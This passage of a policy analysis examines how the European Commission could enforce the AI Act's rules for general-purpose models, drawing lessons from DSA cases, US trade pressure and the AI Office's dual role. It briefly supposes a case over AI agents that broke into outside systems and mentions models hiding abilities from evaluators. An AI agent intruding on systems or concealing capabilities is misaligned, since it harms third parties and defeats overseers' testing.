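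The AI Act's omission of daily penalties for model providers is more serious. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that after a DSA fine, the company must submit a plan to fix the breach and may face periodic payments if it does not comply. Temu had until 28 August to submit its plan, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October, five months after the fine. The AI Act has no comparable procedure for models, so the Commission would have to order any changes separately under Article 93.

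The Commission has made little use of some of its stronger DSA powers. Its list records no inspections of premises and no interim measures imposed. But the TikTok Lite case shows that a threat can be enough. On 22 April 2024, the Commission announced that it intended to impose interim measures on the app, which rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to get around the withdrawal with another rewards programme, and the Commission made the promise binding in August. A model provider would have more reason to resist such a threat, because it could argue that the AI Act gives the Commission no power to carry it out.

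Supervisory fees help pay for the Commission's DSA staff, whereas new posts in the AI Office depend on the EU budget. Adding the same fee to the AI Act might not solve the Office's staffing problem, because the fee is capped at a share of profit and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss because it spends so much on computing power. A fee based on turnover or training computation would be more reliable.

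Under the Digital Services Act, audits and researchers' access to platform data give the Commission evidence it does not have to collect itself. The nearest equivalent to an audit under the AI Act is the outside evaluation that signatories of the Code of Practice often have to arrange. Independent researchers can also test any model that is on sale, but they have no legal right to data on how people use it. For example, they could discover that a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, but not how many users have asked it to.

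### What carries over to AI models

The Commission may open cases about as quickly under the AI Act as it did under the DSA. It opened its DSA case against X about four months after the law's duties began for the largest platforms. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have taken four or five months under the AI Act.

An information request often does not lead to formal proceedings, though. YouTube received five requests between November 2023 and October 2025 and Amazon received three, but the Commission had not opened proceedings against either by early November 2026. The questions that companies received about their models in August might not lead to formal cases either.

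Christoph argues that the first DSA proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously well before any fines. The evidence since then is mixed. X's risk reports left out Grok even though the company was already under investigation. In its preliminary findings of 3 December 2026, the Commission said Meta had identified the risk of scam adverts but failed to learn from experience over its first four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta has not yet had a chance to answer, but if the Commission is right, years of supervision did little to solve that problem.

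Settlements should also be possible under the AI Act, at least for systemic risks. In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress on advertising, recommendations and other subjects, and on the same day issued preliminary findings on illegal products (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*). The fine followed 13 months later, and AliExpress said it would appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). The Commission could split an AI case in the same way, accepting better safeguards for a model while still seeking a fine for a misleading reply.

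The best commitments are easy to check. Meta promised that users would need no more than two clicks to reach its tool for reporting illegal content, compared with 11 to 20 before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Anyone with an account can count the clicks. A promise that an AI model will fail at certain hacking tasks is harder to check, because testing it takes skilled people and the result may change when the model is next updated.

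### Why cases about models will be harder

Slow decisions are more damaging when the product changes quickly. Suppose the Commission opened a case about a general-purpose AI model in January 2027. It would impose a fine in August 2028 at the speed of the Temu case, or in May 2029 at the speed of the AliExpress case. By then the provider would probably have replaced the model several times. X's checkmark, by contrast, stayed largely the same throughout the investigation, so the Commission's findings still described the service when it imposed the fine.

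A late fine could still punish Cedar's provider and deter others, but the Commission would need an early order or binding commitments to protect the public. Even preliminary findings have taken at least seven months under the DSA.

Testing is the other large difference. In the Temu case, regulators commissioned an independent organisation to buy products from the site and test them, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). The testers did not need Temu's cooperation, and product safety law already specified what counted as safe. To test a model's most dangerous abilities, testers may need a version without safeguards, which only the provider can supply, and they have to justify their own measure of what is too dangerous.

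The AI Office could still borrow part of this method. Testers could open ordinary accounts, without a formal decision requesting access, and check whether a model's safeguards work for the public. They could start on the day of release and repeat the test after every update. This would suit a small office and could help it decide when a full evaluation is worth the effort.

Christoph notes that the DSA team also had more staff than the AI Office and experience from years of competition cases. That experience helps with drafting requests, handling confidential files and defending fines in court. The AI Office can learn those skills from colleagues in the same department, but it has to look elsewhere for people who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it.

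## Pressure from the United States

The first companies to face proceedings under Chapter V will probably be American, and the US government has been objecting to the EU's technology rules since early 2025. It has directed most of its threats at the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates competition on the largest platforms, rather than at the AI Act. The clearest exception is its April 2025 letter opposing the Code of Practice.

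| Date | American measure | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Presidential memorandum on foreign fines | DMA and DSA |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | Code of Practice and AI Act |
| July 2025 | Trade framework | Digital rules in general |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees and restrictions on European companies | DMA and DSA |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | DSA and campaigns on online speech |
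| June 2026 | Threat of 100% tariffs | National taxes on digital services |
| July 2026 | Announcement of a trade investigation | Fines on American technology companies |
| August 2026 | Call to honour trade commitments | Supply-chain laws |
| November 2026 | Proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners | Alleged industrial overcapacity |

### The letter against the Code of Practice

The US Mission sent a letter to the Commission and several European governments while the Code was still in draft. It called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to suspend the rollout of the whole AI Act until it had dealt with American concerns, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes the letter's main legal complaint: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act."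 Meta and Google had been making the same argument.

The complaint was partly accurate. For example, the Code calls for outside evaluations in many cases, which the Act does not expressly require. But a voluntary code can include more than the law requires, because a company can decline to sign it.

The Commission answered that it would not back down (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*). An AI Office official said American companies' attitude to the Code had not changed under Trump (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*), and most of the large American developers later signed it.

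### Trade threats

The trade framework of July 2025 capped US tariffs on most EU exports at 15%. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said it contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). In the joint statement on the framework, the US and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement does not mention the AI Act or explain what would make a barrier unjustified, so each side can claim that the text supports its position.

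Greer made that remark five days after the Commission fined X. The following week, Greer's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Fortune (2025) identified the DMA and DSA as the core of the dispute. Even so, the threat to Mistral showed that a European AI developer could face US retaliation over a fine on an American social network.

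In early 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose practices it finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. Bloomberg's *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties* reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer listed discrimination against American technology companies among the possible subjects of new investigations. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the EU's policies towards large American technology firms give the US a legitimate basis for using Section 301, but it prefers a negotiated solution and calls the tool a last resort.

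On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation into EU trade practices, predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer warned that the action against Google could undermine the 2025 EU–US trade framework, according to PPAI's *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker Summer 2026 Update* (2026).

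The trade disputes of late November had other causes. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) reported the tariff proposal on 25 November. According to Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026), the Commission rejected the American claim of European overcapacity and insisted on the 15% tariff ceiling. A separate dispute over steel was straining the trade deal. These disputes matter for the AI Act because they give Washington more ways to retaliate and the Commission more to lose, whatever a particular case is about.

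### Visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four leaders of organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon. The Commission condemned the bans.

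The United States gave the DSA as its reason for banning Breton, although he had also helped to present the proposal for the AI Act in 2021. The bans did not target anyone at the AI Office. Similar bans on its staff would be a practical problem, since most of the companies they supervise are in California and Commission officials have planned trips there to negotiate access to models.

### The American argument and the European reply

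Joel Thayer's case against the DSA and DMA, in *Why Trump’s Tech Defense in the EU Is an ‘America First’ Policy* (2026), starts from comity, the respect that states owe each other when they enforce their laws. The fullest American argument against the AI Act itself comes from Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, also published by ITIF. Nagrath makes three main points:

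- The Act binds companies anywhere in the world if their models reach users in the EU.
- Most of the burden falls on American companies. Of 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European.
- The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company's unrelated businesses increase it.

Nagrath illustrates the last point with Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. Nagrath cites the Act's highest limit, 7% of turnover, but that limit applies to banned AI practices. The limit for general-purpose models is 3%, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or 65% of its projected AI revenue. A company that sold only AI models and earned $13 billion would face a maximum of $390 million for the same breach. Actual fines can be far below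 the limit, as Temu's was under the DSA.

The EU replies that the rules depend on where a company sells its model, not where it is headquartered. When the US threatened European companies in December 2025, the EU said it would keep enforcing its rules "without discrimination", according to *U.S. threatens retaliation over ‘unreasonable’ EU tech regulations* (2025).

American rules also have effects abroad. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and this time it was the Commission that warned against discrimination.

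The objection to the Act's reach is weak for models that companies choose to sell in Europe, but it is stronger when the Commission investigates a test run in California on a model that nobody in Europe could buy.

Nagrath's figures show that American companies dominate the market, but not that the EU discriminates against them. Nagrath also argues that Chinese companies have an advantage because they face no comparable burden, but attributes the lack of a comparable burden to their small share of the European market. Unequal enforcement would be a better ground for complaint. If the Commission fined only companies with assets in the EU, because it could easily collect from them, other companies could break the same rules without being fined.

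The Commission's first requests went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia, which helps its case. It would help more if the Commission also acted against a European or Chinese developer for a comparable failure, such as not publishing a training summary.

### Decisions said to have been softened or delayed

| EU decision | Evidence of American influence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing "large-scale discrimination" from the risks that companies must manage under the Code, March 2025 | Lawmakers feared that the EU was giving way to Trump and American companies | Company lobbying; the change came before the US Mission's letter |
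| Missing the Code's deadline of 2 May 2025 | The letter arrived in the preceding weeks | About 1,000 participants and disputes over the Code's scope |
| Holding back a fine on Google over advertising technology, September 2025 | The EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected | The delay lasted only days |
| Postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, 2026 | The US had asked for a pause in the whole Act | Late standards; European companies wanted a pause too |
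| Narrowing the supply-chain laws | The US wanted them weakened | Pressure from businesses |

The strongest evidence that trade concerns can enter into a decision on an individual company comes from the Google fine. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had objected to the timing of the fine while the EU was waiting for the US to cut its tariffs on cars. The Commission still imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, later the same week.

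American pressure is much harder to separate from company lobbying in the case of the Code. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act blamed both. A month later, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had weakened the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). CCIA Europe, whose members include some of those companies, told Haeck that model providers made up only 5% of the participants. That figure is a poor measure of their influence, because a few companies with expert staff can have more influence than hundreds of other participants. CCIA Europe blamed the delay on months of debate over proposals that went beyond the Act.

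European companies had their own reasons to want the AI Act delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. American pressure may have made that reversal easier, but the missing standards and the demands from European industry seem enough to explain it.

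However, the Commission did not propose to postpone the rules for models, which the US Mission had objected to most directly and which affect American companies most. These would have been the obvious rules to postpone if US pressure had been the main reason for the delay.

The EU's supply-chain laws, which make large companies responsible for environmental harm and human rights abuses among their suppliers, are a similar case. The EU had already narrowed these laws under pressure from businesses, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026), but in August 2026 the US still demanded further concessions.

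Pressure can also discourage new action. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible geopolitical repercussions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have decided against opening an investigation or reduced a fine to avoid a dispute.

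### Decisions taken regardless

The Commission has repeatedly acted against American companies soon after a threat:

| EU decision | American pressure beforehand |
|---|---|
| April 2025: fines on Apple and Meta under the DMA | February memorandum against foreign fines |
| July 2025: publication of the Code of Practice | April letter against it |
| December 2025: fine on X under the DSA | Non-discrimination language in the July trade framework |
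| January 2026: investigation of Grok | Visa bans a month earlier |
| July 2026: €890 million fine on Google | Call by US lawmakers for trade investigations, reported two days earlier |
| August 2026: first information requests under the AI Act | Tariff threat a month earlier |

The letter came from 25 members of Congress, according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter asked for investigations into the DMA and DSA.

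Given this record, a tariff threat alone is unlikely to stop a case under the AI Act. But most of these decisions concerned other laws, and sending questions about a model is much less politically risky than fining its developer or taking the model off the market. The Commission has not yet had to decide whether to take either of those steps.

### What changed in autumn 2026

The US government has itself begun to ask for more checks on advanced models. Lawfare reported in October that an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

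These steps do not mean that the US supports European rules. In September Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", and in November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international regulation but promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules, according to a POLITICO report summarised by Uuk. The EU also supports a Finnish and Norwegian plan for an international AI safety monitor, which 20 more countries have signed, according to the same report.

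The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres had contributed to the result. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was also working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

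The election affects trade policy less than diplomacy. Trump can impose tariffs under Section 301 without a new vote in Congress, and Congress would need enough votes to override his veto if it passed a law to stop him. Democrats who want stricter AI rules at home may also dislike EU fines on American companies.

### How a first case could ease or sharpen the conflict

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic over agents that broke into outside systems would be easier to defend in Washington than the cases against X or Google, because it would not be about political speech or helping European competitors. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, is based in New York. The companies will also find it harder to argue that the Commission's questions are unreasonable if their new auditors examine the same weaknesses.

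The same American measures could make the dispute worse. If auditors already examine the companies under an arrangement with the White House, the US government could argue that a European investigation duplicates those audits and that a fine is a second penalty for something US authorities are already handling. The Commission would reply that a voluntary American audit does not show whether a company has met its duties under EU law. An agreement to share audit results would reduce the duplication, but each side would still decide for itself what is safe enough.

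Access to models could cause a more direct clash. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. If it did the same to a model the Commission was evaluating, the company could not give European testers access without breaking American law, and the Commission could fine it for keeping them out. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent failures, so the company would have a reasonable defence, but the evaluation would still stop. The US and the EU could avoid this by agreeing in advance that approved testers may use a restricted model on the company's own servers.

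Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings in December or January, while the EU and the United States are arguing over new tariffs. Any fine would come later, and under the DSA fines have taken at least 19 months, so the Commission could begin a case now and still have time to negotiate with Washington. But the Trump administration may respond before any fine. Within two weeks of the X decision, it threatened companies that had nothing to do with the case, including Mistral.

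## The Commission as both promoter and regulator of AI

The Commission also has its own reasons to be lenient with some AI companies or hard on others, because it is trying to build up a European AI industry while supervising the companies in it. The AI Office has had both tasks since it was created in 2024.

### Two tasks in one office

*Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (European Commission, 2024) makes the Office responsible for investigating possible infringements, testing models and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions. It also requires the Office to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" in ways that help the EU's competitiveness and growth.

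The Office's operating budget comes from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology in the EU. Enforcement may therefore compete for money with projects that spread the use of AI.

When the Office opened, two of its five units dealt with rules and safety, and the other three with research, public benefit and innovation policy, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. All the units report to the same director, and their department, DG CONNECT, also handles EU investment in AI and supercomputing. Henna Virkkunen is the commissioner for both the Office and this investment.

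The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists the AI Omnibus among the initiatives that promote the development and adoption of AI. The Commission thus presents a change to the law it enforces as a way to help the industry.

### Current programmes

| Programme | Start | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI4EU | 2024 | New uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector |
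| AI Continent action plan | April 2025 | Growth and competitiveness, in areas such as healthcare, cars and science |
| Apply AI Strategy | October 2025 | Adoption of AI, particularly by smaller companies |
| AI gigafactories | Call opened July 2026 | Up to seven very large computing centres for advanced AI |
| Industrial AI Strategy | In preparation | Use of AI in industry; a special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, took office in June 2026 |

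The largest published sums by far are for the gigafactories. The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money, including member states' contributions, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site, or €28–35 billion for all seven. But only about €1 billion was firm when bidding opened, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

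In a 2025 speech quoted by Open Future, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the gigafactories would help start-ups "develop, train, and deploy their next-generation AI models". Start-ups that do this are model providers under Chapter V, so the Commission would be supporting companies it also has to supervise.

### Where the roles could conflict

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) argues that the Commission has an incentive to spare national champions from enforcement when it needs their governments' support for a law or the EU budget. Mistral is the obvious example among model developers. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investor, is among the buyers of Mistral's future computing capacity.

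Favouritism would be hard to detect. If the AI Office asked Mistral fewer questions than Meta, outsiders could not tell whether this was because Mistral is French or because it has signed the Code of Practice and Meta has not.

The bias could also work the other way. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, warns that the Commission might penalise foreign companies unfairly in the belief that this would make Europe less dependent on them.

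**Allocating staff.** About half of the Office's staff work outside the two enforcement units. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the post of head of AI Safety was vacant from the Office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025. Such a long vacancy in a central enforcement post could reflect a preference for promoting AI over regulating it, but the Office's general difficulties with hiring could explain it equally well.

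**Ordering changes.** Suppose Birch's provider is a European company that rents much of a gigafactory's computing power. If the Commission withdrew Birch from the market, the provider might need less of that power, and the gigafactory, which has public funding, would lose income. The Commission would have a financial reason to prefer a milder order, even if its testers advised withdrawal.

The AI Office investigates and drafts decisions on fines, but the Commission decides whether to adopt them. Normally, the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, make that decision together. They include the commissioners for trade and industry, who may be more aware of the cost of a fine than of the risk from a model.

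### Documented cases

There are few documented cases of such a conflict affecting enforcement, and the clearest ones concern other laws. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine on Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than 30 civil society organisations called the delay a capitulation to the United States. The Commission fined Google under the DMA in July 2026, but it is unclear whether this was the same fine.

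That report and the one about the trade commissioner's objection to an earlier Google fine suggest that senior politicians can delay a case that officials consider ready. However, the reported motive was trade, not a wish to help European AI companies.

The best evidence that the Commission's role in promoting AI affects the AI Act concerns legislation. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The delay to the high-risk rules is consistent with that finding, though it also had other causes.

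In March 2026 Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act incorrectly. This offers little reassurance about the AI Act, because the Commission could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. Bruegel also points out that biased inaction is hard to prove, because only the Commission and the company have the information needed to judge whether a case was justified.

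A study of American banks, cited by Bruegel, gives some reason for concern. It found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. Zenner and Koomen put the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels at a record €151 million in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021. But the banking study concerns lobbying, which a regulator with no promotional role could also face.

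### The case for combining the roles

The strongest argument for keeping enforcement inside the Commission is that it keeps technical knowledge there. Officials who handle cases learn where a law is unclear or out of date, and can use this when they draft amendments. Bruegel notes that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added them after the release of ChatGPT. While the rules are still changing this quickly, moving the enforcement experts to a separate agency would deprive the Commission of people it needs to write them.

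Contact with industry is also useful, because staff who help companies adopt AI may hear about new products and problems before they appear in formal reports. The founding decision requires the Office to set up forums with developers. The risk is that officials come to see the companies mainly as partners.

Supporters also see regulation and investment as parts of one policy. A paper published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that investment will not help European start-ups grow unless the EU first makes room for them in markets that foreign companies dominate. This may be a good argument for using competition law, but it is a poor one for using Chapter V, which concerns safety, copyright and transparency. If the Commission used Chapter V to make room for Mistral, it would be doing what Bruegel warns against, and its American critics would be right.

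The practical benefits of housing the AI Office within the Commission may also be smaller than they seem. According to Zenner and Koomen, the AI Office and the teams for the DMA and DSA have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes. Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the AI Office and the DSA team connect their risk assessments.

### Existing checks on the Commission

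| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU courts | Annul Commission decisions; cancel or change fines | Can rarely help an outsider who wants the Commission to open a case |
| European Ombudsman | Investigate complaints of poor administration, such as unexplained delay | Its recommendations are not binding |
| European Parliament | Question commissioners, set up inquiry committees, dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority | Cannot direct an individual case |
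| AI Board | Give its opinion before an evaluation | The Commission can disregard it |
| Scientific panel | Issue qualified alerts | The Commission can close an alert without acting |
| Advisory Forum | Advise on how to apply the Act | No formal role in individual cases |

Parliament is the most active political check. Its questions led Virkkunen to disclose how many people work on AI safety. Its working group on the AI Act has examined how enforcement is structured and heard from the European Data Protection Supervisor in March 2026 (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). In November 2025 the Socialists and Democrats, one of Parliament's largest groups, reportedly asked for a formal inquiry into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the DSA. Such an inquiry could examine cases the Commission never opened, which a court would seldom do.

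The Advisory Forum represents companies, academics and civil society. The Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*. In November the Forum elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial, Uuk reports.

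These advisory bodies depend on the Office they advise. Under the founding decision, the Office provides the AI Board's secretariat, and it organises meetings and prepares documents for the Forum and the panel. Like the Commission, the Board deals with both promoting and regulating AI. At its November meeting, members discussed the use of AI in industry and the growth of European AI companies, as well as market surveillance and banned practices. The members represent governments, some of which have leading national companies to protect.

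### Proposals for an independent enforcer

While Parliament was drafting its position on the AI Act, the two members leading the work proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency*. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook* reports that conservative members had objected to an agency because of the cost.

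An agency independent of the Commission might still both promote and regulate AI. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted the agency to support small innovators as well as regulate. Pavlidis also argues, in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, that a stronger agency would serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. An agency with those tasks would be freer from trade politics than the Commission but could still favour European developers.

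Zenner and Koomen make the most detailed current proposal. (Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the MEP who has criticised the Commission's enforcement, but writes in a personal capacity.) They would turn HaDEA, an existing agency that manages EU funding for health and digital projects, into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. It would work as follows:

- An executive board, rather than the commissioners, would decide on infringements and fines under the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA.
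- The Council would appoint the chair from a Commission shortlist after Parliament's approval. Politicians in office and senior Commission officials could not apply.
- Supervisory fees from companies would supplement a protected budget.
- The agency would start with 450 to 500 staff, including 140 for general-purpose models and data. About 350 would come from the Commission's own teams.
- Each stage of a case would have a legal deadline.

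The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk. This would leave some room for favouritism, because the Commission could decline to designate a capable European model trained with less than 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which would limit the Commission's discretion.

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA but advises against one for the AI Act while the rules are still changing quickly. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by 2028. That answers only part of the objection, because AI may still be changing just as fast.

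Both papers use game theory to argue that independence would weaken foreign threats. Suppose the EU gains 3 points and the United States loses 1 when a rule is enforced, while a US tariff would make the EU lose 5 and the United States 2. If the Commission expects a tariff in response, it does better to give way and get 0 points than to enforce the rule and get 3 − 5 = −2. If an independent agency will enforce the rule regardless, the United States loses 1 point without a tariff and 3 with one, so it has no reason to impose the tariff.

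The argument depends on the United States wanting only to change the agency's decision. It might still use tariffs to get the law changed, and the Commission would keep its power to propose amendments. Independence also does not prevent threats. In January 2026, the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over an investigation of X by Ofcom, a regulator the British government does not control.

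EU law would also limit the powers an agency could be given. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not delegate broad policy discretion to outside bodies. In a 2014 case about the EU's securities regulator, the Court accepted some discretion if the law sets clear conditions and courts can review the decisions. Bruegel considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act than for the DMA because much of the work is technical. But deciding whether a company has reduced a systemic risk enough requires judgement, so a provider fined by the agency would probably challenge its powers on this ground.

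The political obstacles may be larger. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Brussels and national capitals have been reluctant to give up powers and that member states do not want to pay for a costly new body. Ministers from 13 countries did discuss a single digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel.

Smaller changes could come sooner. The Commission could give the enforcement units a separate budget and management, which would protect their staff but leave the final decision with the commissioners. The Robert Schuman Foundation has proposed separating investigation from some decisions in competition law, but Zenner and Koomen believe this would require a treaty change. A duty to publish the reasons for closing a qualified alert would be easier to introduce, and would allow Parliament and the Ombudsman to examine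 those reasons.

The Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of EU digital law due in early 2027, will look at how the supervisory systems work together, according to CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026). Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and, by August 2029, the possible need for an EU agency. The AI Office's founding decision makes it responsible for reviewing the Act, so the Office may help assess whether another body should take over its own work.
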